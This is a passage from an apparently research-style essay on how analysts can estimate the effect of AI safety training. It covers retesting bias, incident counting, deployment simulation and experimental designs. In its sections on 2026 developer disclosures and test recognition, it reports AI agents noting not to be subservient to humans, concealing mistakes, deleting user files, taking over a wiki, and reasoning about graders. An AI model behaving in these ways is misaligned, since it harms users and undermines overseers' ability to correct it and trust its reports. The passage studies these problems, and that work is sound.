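The calculations so far assume that each candidate takes the test once. If a developer retests failures, a candidate with a 16% chance of passing each time has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.84³) of passing at least once in three independent tries. A candidate with a 2.3% chance each time has nearly a 7% chance. An analyst who weights by the error of a single test would therefore use the wrong probabilities.

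Retesting also breaks ordinary regression discontinuity. The method allows candidates some influence over their scores, but not precise control over which side of the cut-off they land on. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show that retakes undermine the method even though a retake never guarantees a pass, because only candidates who failed get another chance.

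Suppose the developer in the running example retests every failed candidate once, replaces the old score with the new one, and trains only the candidates that fail again. The candidates recorded just below the cut-off have all failed twice, and their true scores before training average −0.33. Those recorded just above it passed either the first test or the retest, and their true scores average −0.11. If the training adds 1, regression discontinuity estimates an effect of 0.78. If the training adds nothing, the estimate is −0.22, which would make the training appear to reduce safety.

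Analysts commonly check for this kind of problem by counting the units on each side of the cut-off. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) discusses versions of this check for scores that take only certain values. Here, three times as many candidates would score just above the cut-off as just below it, which is obvious in a large data set. With forty candidates, about eight would score within half a point above the cut-off and three within half a point below, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time.

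If the developer kept the first scores, the analyst can fix this by applying the fuzzy design to the first test and treating the retest as part of what happens to candidates that fail the first test. Just below the first cut-off, half of the candidates fail the retest and get the training, and just above it none do. Later safety jumps by 0.5 at the cut-off, and dividing that by the 1/2 difference in the share trained gives the effect of 1 for the candidates that would fail the retest.

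## Counting incidents when some models were never released

In most of the calculations so far, the analyst could observe a model's later safety. In practice, the analyst has to count incidents instead. The count depends on how much people used the model and on who noticed and reported the harm. A model the developer never released has no public count.

### Defining the incident rate

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend defining four things before counting: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what event counts as an incident, and the period covered. In their main example, the analyst starts with all conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts as incidents those each year in which an AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

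Dividing incidents by all conversations, instead of only those on the relevant topic, would give a different answer. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of conversations about self-harm, but these make up 0.1% of one model's conversations and 0.3% of the other's. Per 100,000 total conversations, the first model causes one incident and the second causes three, although they are equally safe.

Comparisons between models also depend on the unit of use. A model with 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations and ten replies per conversation has 5 incidents per 100,000 replies. Another model with the same rate per reply but twenty replies per conversation has 100 incidents per 100,000 conversations.

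The rates of different types of incident can move in opposite directions, which a single total would hide. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues found that hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7. A total would also hide changes in rarer types. In GPT-5.4's traffic, fabricated facts (322 per 100,000) outnumbered all eleven types of disallowed content combined (312), so a doubling of extremist content from 4.6 would barely change the total.

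The most severe incidents are the hardest to compare because they are so rare. Suppose remedial training halves the rate of one type of severe incident from one in 10 million conversations to one in 20 million. An analyst would need roughly 460 million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### How a comparison can reverse

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count combines the amount of use, the harm per unit of use, and the chance that someone observes and reports the harm. Outer safeguards, such as filters that block a harmful reply, complicate the count further. In this invented example, remedial training makes model B safer than model A, but the public count makes it look less safe.

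| | Model A, no remedial training | Model B, remedial training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harmful replies per 100,000 conversations | 60 | 50 |
| Share that filters block | 50% | 20% |
| Harmful replies that reach users | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| Share that anyone detects | 10% | 20% |
| Share of detected replies that someone reports publicly | 10% | 15% |
| Public incident count | 30 | 480 |

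Model B has 16 times as many public incidents as Model A. Per 100,000 conversations, A has 0.3 incidents and B has 1.2, so B still looks four times worse. Correcting for detection and reporting raises the rates to 30 for A and 40 for B. B looks safer only when the analyst also counts the replies that the filters blocked, which raises the rates to 60 for A and 50 for B.

Whether to count those replies depends on which effect the analyst wants to estimate. If the filters differ for reasons unrelated to the training, the analyst should count harmful replies before filtering. But if the developer loosened model B's filters because the training had made it look safer, the looser filters result from the training. A regulator concerned with harm to the public would then want to compare 30 with 40.

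Reporting delays can also bias the comparison. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days across 75 incidents with driverless cars. Suppose reports about AI models took equally long on average, with exponentially distributed delays. If incidents occurred at a steady rate, 59% of the incidents so far would be on record after a model's first year in use, but only 22% after its first 90 days. Models held back for remedial training are released later, so their recorded incident rates would be lower at first even if the training did nothing. The analyst can avoid this bias by comparing the same number of days after each release and allowing the same time for reports to arrive.

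### What public databases record

The AI Incident Database is crowdsourced and relies mainly on news reports. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A separate monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026.

These numbers are tiny compared with the amount of use. Williams and colleagues measured disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, or about 770 cases in a sample of 700,000 conversations. That is more than twice the database's total for all AI systems in 2025, though most such replies are presumably far less serious than the events newspapers report.

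One entry can also represent many events. For their question about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase. They estimated that the number of harmful events these entries represent grew at least five-thousandfold, from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because a few of the later entries describe large groups of users.

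Driverless cars are a rare case where a news-based incident record can be checked against a better one, because California requires companies to report collisions and also has figures for the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues inferred when the risk was growing, stable or falling, first from the AI Incident Database and then from the mandatory reports. The two sets of results agreed barely more often than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.062 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

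Some database entries name a model version. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't include how much the model was used, so an analyst can't calculate an incident rate from it. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most types of AI harm, data on use either don't exist or aren't public.

Incidents are also hard to attribute when one company builds a product on another's model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked 1,901 incidents to the companies that provided or deployed the AI system, but its main analysis did not link them to the maker of a general-purpose model inside another company's product. That suits a study of corporate disclosures, but an analyst of safety training needs to know which model the product used. According to the paper, news-based databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI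 companies.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting misbehavior by its agents and published six reports with it. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an unreleased version of Astra that, 27 times during training, left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes "many" times about concealing mistakes. An OpenAI researcher called the 27 notes relatively infrequent. That may be right, but to calculate a rate, outsiders would need to know how many training tasks the model attempted.

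By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and the company had often learned of them only months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One of the four newest cases involved a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and another involved a model described only as "an internal model".

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. Future counts may therefore rise even if its models behave no worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

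Which incidents a company discloses also depends on what it considers worth disclosing. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had chosen not to publicize this because it resembled incidents the company had already shared. If a developer discloses only new kinds of misbehavior, an analyst can learn which kinds occur but not how often.

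Outside tests can have the same gap. OpenAI described an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which investigators identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another lab's models. This doesn't show that Sol was safer, because the other lab's models might have made far more attempts. The institute had also switched off Sol's cyber safeguards, so Sol's two events occurred without the protection that public users would have had.

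Legal reporting duties don't give outsiders the missing incident data. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these reports go to the authorities, not the public.

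### When a model has no public record

A withheld model's public incident count is missing, and treating it as zero can badly mislead an analyst. Suppose the developer in the forty-candidate example never released the twenty models it had picked for remedial training, and never trained them further. The twenty released models average 46 incidents per 100,000 conversations. If the developer had released the other twenty as they were, they would have averaged

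(10 × 70 + 8 × 60 + 2 × 50) / 20 = 64.

An analyst who entered zero for the withheld models would conclude that the worst scorers were perfectly safe. Entering the released models' average of 46 would also be too favorable, because the developer withheld the others for their low scores. Using released models from the same score band would be better, and gives the correct rates of 60 for the eight lower-middle scorers and 50 for the two upper-middle scorers. But the developer released none of the ten lowest scorers, so the public record has no comparable models for estimating their rate of 70.

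Incidents during internal use can't simply replace the missing count, partly because staff use a model much less than the public would. If staff have 5,000 conversations with a withheld model and none goes wrong, the upper end of a 95% interval for its true incident rate is still 60 per 100,000 conversations.

Internal use also differs from public use. OpenAI and Anthropic blamed much of their agents' misbehavior in the summer of 2026 on operational mistakes that gave agents online access, and on tasks that were too difficult or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Ordinary users may rarely create those conditions, but they do things that no tester thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, points out that some failures appear only across the full range of real use. An internal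 rate could therefore be higher or lower than the public rate would have been.

Comparing a withheld model's internal record with a released model's public record would mix differences in work and monitoring with any effect of training. A developer could instead compare both models' internal records for the same kind of work under the same monitoring. This would measure differences in internal incidents, which is useful to a company that wants to protect its own systems. Outsiders could rarely make this comparison. MIT's classification of the AI Incident Database puts only 2% of reported incidents before deployment.

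### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation offers another way to estimate the missing rate. It works in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have an AI grader with fixed instructions label the replies. The share it flags for each type of misbehavior is the predicted rate.
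5. If the developer releases the model, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

The study tracked 20 categories, eleven of disallowed content and nine of other behavior, such as lying about tool use. It used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at that model's real rates, although they had improved the method after its release. They made the predictions for the earlier models retrospectively.

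The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. The results therefore describe only part of what the models did.

### How accurate the predictions were

The simulations did best at predicting the direction of large changes. For disallowed content, there were only 13 such changes. The simulations got 12 right (92%), and OpenAI's older evaluations got 7 (54%). The results were closer when smaller changes were included, at 20 of 27 for the simulations and 16 of 27 for the older evaluations.

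In three of their six misses, the older evaluations predicted no change because they had found no failures on extremist content in any of the models. These ties are still a weakness in a test, but a different one from predicting a fall when the rate rises.

The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, across 60 combinations of category and model, is weaker evidence than it seems that the method can compare models. Some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by predicting which ones are common. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulations and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

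Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulations would beat the previous model's rates overall, but in the formal comparison they did not (p = 0.66). The simulations had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories. These included eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only three of the nine that changed less. Someone who expects little change will therefore often do better by reusing the old rates, but can't know beforehand which rates will change little.

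The evidence that the simulations beat the older evaluations at predicting exact rates is also fragile. The p-value was 0.13 for the first predictions, 0.006 after the researchers improved the method, and 0.047 after they corrected errors in the analysis. Because they made those corrections after seeing the results, they do not treat the last figure as confirmation.

The simulations' accuracy varied widely by category. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulations predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the real figure was 207. They also predicted that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127, but they rose to 322. The largest error was for the use of the browser as a calculator, which the simulations underpredicted 21-fold.

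To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' messages were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulated setting, such as tools that worked differently. These differences in the setting explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the setting, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the predictions, which is larger than the gap between 60 and 50 in the invented example.

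### Test recognition and changes over time

GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. Williams and colleagues also looked for reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want. They found it in 62% to 76% of replies in traditional alignment tests, but in 0.12% of real traffic. The rate of such reasoning in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

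For this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed conversations it had taken part in. A candidate model would instead continue conversations that another model began, and might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

The real weekly rates also varied while a single model was in use. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change when OpenAI replaced the model with the next one. The change between models was larger only for the categories that varied most. OpenAI updated its system prompts during these periods, so it isn't clear how much of the variation came from users.

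An incident rate therefore describes a model in a particular period. With 200,000 conversations, a rate of 50 per 100,000 has a standard error of 5 per 100,000, but this doesn't account for drift from week to week. If one model's record comes from December and another's from March, the drift could easily be larger than the effect of the training. An analyst should compare models over the same weeks where possible, or replay the same conversations with both.

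### Estimating a withheld model's rate

Replaying the same conversations with a released and a withheld model removes most of the differences in the example of models A and B. Both models get the same number of conversations on the same subjects, the same grader checks every reply, and nobody has to report anything. The developer can also leave the filters off for both. The developer can then measure how often each model misbehaves in each way. If the developer kept a low-scoring model's original checkpoint, it can also measure the rates that model would have had without remedial training.

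The analyst should compare the withheld model's simulated rate with the released model's simulated rate, even though the released model also has a real rate. Suppose a withheld model uses the browser as a calculator in 2 of every 100,000 simulated replies. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000, which suggests that the two models behave about the same. Using GPT-5.4's real rate of 35.2 instead would make the withheld model look almost 18 times better. Comparing two simulated rates cancels out errors in the simulation if they affect both models equally, but they may not.

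A simulated rate still measures how often a model gives bad replies, not how much harm they cause. It covers only the next reply, so it misses harm that builds up over a conversation. It also usually misses rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

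For models that a developer used only internally, the method could estimate incidents during that use. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees worked with a coding agent, and had another AI model simulate the files and network services that the agent would have used. When they gave the simulating model the original session, the code, and records of past tool use, a detector could no longer tell real sessions from simulated ones. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions.

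Outsiders can run the simulations on public conversations instead, but they would still need access to the withheld model. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat simulations correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

All these accuracy figures come from models that OpenAI had deployed, and the method may be less accurate for withheld ones. If a developer withholds a model because it can do something new, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, conversations with an older model will contain few requests for the new ability. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method stays accurate after such a jump in ability.

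Regression to the mean could also distort future checks of predicted rates against real ones. If a developer releases the candidates with the lowest simulated rates, the real rates of those models will tend to be higher than predicted. Candidates whose simulated rates were too high by chance will tend to stay withheld, so nobody will discover those errors.

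## Comparisons that need fewer assumptions

In the methods so far, the analyst tries to reconstruct why a developer safety-trained or released some models and not others. The analyst has much less to reconstruct if the developer plans ahead and either chooses those models at random or trains the same model with and without safety training. Both designs still need enough models.

### How many models a comparison needs

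Suppose a developer randomly chooses 15 of 30 models for remedial training, and an analyst compares the incident rates of the two groups. Incident rates tend to differ by multiples, so the analyst works with their natural logarithms. Assume the log rates in each group have a standard deviation of 1. If a typical model in a group causes 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations, about two thirds of the models in that group cause between 18 and 136.

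The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.37. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level, an effect must be 2.8 times the standard error. That is 1.02 on the log scale, or about a 2.8-fold difference in rates, so the training would have to prevent nearly two thirds of incidents. Detecting a halving of the incident rate would take 33 models in each group, and detecting a fall from 60 incidents to 50 would take about 470 in each group.

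A standard deviation of 1 is a plausible guess. The rates that Williams and colleagues published for four GPT-5 models give standard deviations of about 0.2 for self-harm, 0.6 for hateful content and 1.6 for extremist content, where the counts are very small. Models from different companies, with different users, would probably vary more.

Testing each model more thoroughly reduces measurement noise, but it doesn't remove the scatter caused by any real differences among the 30 models. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

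### Why related models count for less

The calculation treats the 30 models as independent, but models from one family are not, because they share data, code and often a starting checkpoint. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at pairs of models that had both got a question wrong. The two models were about 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer, and about 8 points more likely if they shared an architecture. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, adds a term for each model family to its regressions because confidence intervals would otherwise be too narrow.

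If a group consists of families with m models each, and the outcomes of two models in a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This is called the design effect. With three families of five models and a correlation of 0.5, it is 3, so the 15 models provide only as much information as 5 independent ones. The smallest detectable effect rises from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Adding more checkpoints from the same three families hardly helps, because at this correlation three families can never provide more information than 3 / 0.5 = 6 independent models.

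Correlations can be much higher than 0.5. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the later training examples for 19%. By those rough figures, two models from one pretraining run have a correlation of 0.81 and together give about as much information as 1.1 independent models.

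All this applies when every model in a family is in the same group. If the developer instead puts one member of a family in each group, the family's shared qualities cancel out of the comparison.

### Training paired copies

A developer can copy a checkpoint and train the two copies identically, except that one gets the safety training and the other gets the same amount of unrelated training. The developer then replays the same real conversations with both copies and calculates the log of the ratio of their incident rates. The average of this log ratio over many pairs estimates the effect of the safety training.

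If this log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.4 across 15 pairs, its average has a standard error of 0.4 / √15 = 0.10, and the developer can detect an effect of about 1.3-fold. Detecting a fall from 60 incidents to 50 would take 38 pairs, or 76 models, compared with about 940 models in separate groups.

The figure of 0.4 may be too low. If the variance shares that Chang and colleagues found also held for log incident rates with a standard deviation of 1, the log ratio would have a standard deviation of 0.62, and 15 pairs would detect only effects that are 1.6-fold or larger. Chance in training can have a considerable effect by itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that small models trained on the same data with different random seeds had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Rare harms add counting error.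 If each copy writes 200,000 replies and a harm occurs in 5 of every 100,000, each copy produces about ten cases, and counting error alone could give the log ratio a standard deviation of 0.45.

The computing time needed depends on where the copies diverge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20,000 H100 chip-hours per model. Fifteen pairs would take 600,000. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI to the training data reduced the share of misaligned choices on a multiple-choice test from 45% to 9%. After both models received the same further training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the share was 34% without the added documents and 9% with them. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could share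 the first nine tenths between the copies and save most of the computing time.

However, that experiment trained only one model per condition. Its error bars cover variation across wordings of the test questions, not across training runs, so it provides only one pair of models for estimating a general effect.

Developers already have some pairs of models that differ in safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the training data. OpenAI then trained this version to answer every request, so comparing it with the ordinary GPT-4o would measure safety training against training to comply. That would probably exaggerate the effect of safety training.

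The main weakness of paired copies is that nobody should release the untrained ones, so the developer has to rely on simulated use, which can be inaccurate. If safety training makes a model better at recognizing the simulation, the resulting error affects only the trained copy and doesn't cancel out in the comparison.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

A developer can also randomize remedial training among candidates that score near the cut-off, which statisticians call a tie-breaker design. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) describes the simplest version, which replaces the cut-off with two thresholds. In the running example, the developer might train every candidate that scores below −0.95, train none that scores above 0.95, and toss a coin to decide whether to train each candidate in the half between.

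With forty candidates, about twenty would enter the lottery. Comparing the ten winners with the ten losers, adjusted for their observed scores, gives a standard error of 0.32, so the smallest detectable effect on later safety is about 0.9. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400 candidates in the lottery and about 785 in all. That is far more than one developer has, but far fewer than the nearly 5,700 needed when a fixed cut-off decides release and the analyst compares candidates within half a point of it.

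The lottery leaves some of the candidates that would have benefited most untrained, and trains others that needed it less. If training helps every candidate equally, the lottery doesn't reduce the average benefit, because the developer trains as many candidates as before. Owen and Varian work out the trade-off for a model with evenly spaced scores and a separate straight line for each group. Randomizing the middle half of candidates loses a quarter of the extra benefit from choosing by score, but makes the estimate 2.3 times as efficient as with a fixed cut-off, so the developer needs fewer than half as many candidates for the same precision. Randomizing everyone makes the estimate four times as efficient but loses all of that extra benefit.

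One release can still be bad even when the average is acceptable. The developer can guard against this by admitting to the study only candidates that meet a minimum standard, or by running the untrained ones only in simulation. If there isn't enough computing time to retrain every borderline candidate, some will go without training anyway, so the developer may not need to withhold it for the study. A random draw is a fair way to choose which candidates to retrain.

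The result applies only to borderline candidates. The analyst also has to follow all of them, including any the developer later withholds, or the selection bias will return.

### Assigning users at random

Most developers release a new version to a few users before everyone gets it. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, one with an extra round of safety training, and both are safe enough to release. The developer can randomly assign users to the two versions for a few weeks, apply the same filters to both and count harmful replies with the same grader. This measures behavior in real use, and the two groups of users differ in risk only by chance.

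Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, does something similar with versions of the chatbot's instructions. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe eight rounds in which the company randomly assigned users to the current instructions or one of up to three alternatives for about 48 hours. An automated system checked every reply for safety violations and sycophancy. In one round, the company rejected instructions meant to make the chatbot briefer because 13.78% of the replies were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% under the current instructions.

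Fewer than 100 replies per version would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Safety violations were much rarer, at 0.010% for the brief version and 0.018% for the current one. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 340,000 replies per version, even if all replies were independent. Detecting a fall from 60 to 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations with the same probability would take about 860,000 conversations with each version. If each user has twenty conversations with outcomes correlated at 0.05, the design effect nearly doubles that number.

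A large developer can collect that many conversations, but the experiment still compares only two models. If the effect of this kind of training varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, even a perfect measurement on one pair could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.2 as an estimate for models in general. The comparison also can't show the total effect of safety training, because the developer can't ethically give the public a version without any.

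Developers that test several versions should also correct the winner's result for the luck that helped it win. Slingshot AI kept the version with the best next-day return rate in each round, and the measured gains added up to 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues corrected for luck by multiplying each result's distance from the average by a factor with the same formula as reliability, which reduced the total to 13.2%.

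### From scores to incidents in two steps

A developer that can't run an experiment on incidents may still know how training affects scores, since it can score withheld candidates as easily as released ones. It can combine this with what released models show about scores and incidents:

1. Estimate the effect of training on the average score, using all candidates. Suppose it is 1.
2. Among released models that all had the same safety training, estimate how much the log incident rate changes for each extra point of observed score. Suppose the slope is −0.4.
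3. Multiply the two, and divide by the reliability of the score, here 0.5.

The estimated effect is 1 × (−0.4) / 0.5 = −0.8. Since e^(−0.8) is 0.45, the training prevents about 55% of incidents.

Step 3 is necessary because error in the scores flattens the slope. When two models' observed scores differ by 1 point, the higher-scoring one's true score is only half a point higher on average, so a slope of −0.4 per observed point means −0.8 per true point. Training raises the true score by a full point, so the −0.8 slope applies. Without the correction, we would estimate a 33% reduction.

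Using only released models in step 2 does not bias the slope if release depended only on the observed score and unrelated factors, because a straight line has the same slope in its upper half as over its whole length. It does bias a comparison of averages. The reliability must still come from all candidates. Dividing by 0.33, the retest correlation among released models alone, would wrongly give −1.2.

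Technology companies use similar shortcuts to predict the long-term effects of a product change on users. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), the simplest is to multiply a short-run effect by a conversion factor. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) shows that using several noisy measures together reduces the flattening. If each has a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, four would give −0.64 without correction and nine would give −0.72. Safety tests that share a judge would help less because their errors are related.

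The method assumes that log incident rates change linearly with the true score, and that training affects incidents only through the true score. The second assumption is less likely to hold. In the earlier case where training adds 1 to the true score but only 0.4 to safety in deployment, the real effect would be −0.32, but the two steps would still give −0.8. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a real example of such a gap. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment in standard evaluations, but much of it returned when the prompt concerned coding.

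The slope can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to training. If careful developers have both higher scores and better filters, the slope will include the filters' effect on incidents. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes like this can make the method overestimate effects. The estimated effect can even have the wrong direction, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

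OpenAI's figures show that such a slope can be unreliable. For each type of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating three models' failure rates on the company's older tests to their rates in real use. For sexual content, the models that failed the tests more often failed less often in real use. A line fitted to the published figures predicts about 54 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 110.

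Adding models would make the estimate more precise, but only slowly. Suppose the score effect comes from forty candidates, half of them trained, and the slope comes from twenty earlier releases. Suppose also that log incident rates have a standard deviation of 1 among models with the same training. Even if the analyst knew the reliability exactly, the 95% interval around the estimate of −0.8 would run from about −1.9 to 0.3, or from an 85% reduction in incidents to a 35% increase.

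### What open models already offer

Outsiders can study safety training on open models whose makers publish a checkpoint from each stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describe two such releases, which also include training code and details of the data. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, assembled seven families, each with a base model, a version trained on example answers and a version trained further. If the log ratios had a standard deviation of 0.4, seven pairs would be enough to detect an effect of about 1.5-fold.

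But consecutive checkpoints differ in more than safety training. In the last stage, four of the seven families learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The other three used different forms of reinforcement learning, and one of them is a mathematics model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that models acquire most of their safety when they learn to follow instructions, a stage in which developers commonly mix safety examples with other training examples.

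Comparing branches trained from the same base model has the same problem. After its final training stage, the Instruct branch of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, and the Think branch to 7.6%. Latif and colleagues caution that the branches had different data and objectives, so the gap does not isolate the effect of training a model to reason. Five other versions of OLMo 3, trained by reinforcement learning for purposes such as coding and mathematics, gave unsafe answers to between 10.3% and 55.7% of the requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Training with no stated safety purpose can evidently change the rate of unsafe answers a great deal.

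Open training data allow a cleaner comparison. Tice and colleagues used OLMo 3 instruction data containing 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples. Outside researchers could repeat the instruction training with ordinary examples in place of the safety ones, and do the same for other model families.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came close to this design. They trained one copy of an early OLMo 2 checkpoint on 500 million more words and word fragments of ordinary web text, and another on the same amount of text about safety. Both copies then got the same further training, repeated with three random seeds. After learning from example answers, they refused harmful requests about equally often. The next stage, which taught them to prefer better answers, reduced refusals of these requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy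 and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. The 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across the seeds.

Matching models on their scores can also mislead. An analyst who matched the two copies on their scores before the last stage would have considered them equally safe, yet they responded differently to the same training. The difference almost vanished when the added text was a much smaller share of all the training, so it may not matter for the largest models.

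Open models have no central record of incidents because people run them on their own computers, so outsiders would have to rely on simulations with public conversations.

### What developers would have to publish

For closed models, outsiders depend on the developer's records. Every design needs a list of candidates that gives each one's family, starting checkpoint and training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose, includes two relevant questions from an existing transparency index: whether a developer discloses every stage of training, and whether it describes the purpose of each. Good answers would tell an analyst what the treatment was. The rest depends on the design:

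| Comparison | Further records needed |
|---|---|
| Paired copies | What differed in the copies' training; the number of simulated replies and of harmful ones, by type, for each copy |
| Lots near the cut-off | Both thresholds; each candidate's score, chance of training and draw; whether it got the training; later results for all candidates, including withheld ones |
| Users assigned at random | Dates, filters and the method of assignment; users, conversations and harmful replies for each version, before and after filtering |
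| Two steps from scores | Original scores for all candidates, including withheld ones; results of repeated tests; incident rates and amount of use for each released model |

The developer should also register its plan before seeing the results. With 20 types of misbehavior and a 5% threshold for each, an analyst would expect one false alarm even if training did nothing. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for this, but only if the developer reports every comparison it made.

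OpenAI has already published test results and real incident rates for four GPT-5 models. An outsider would need the same data for many more models, as well as the scores of the candidates that OpenAI never released. None of these records would reveal a user's conversations.
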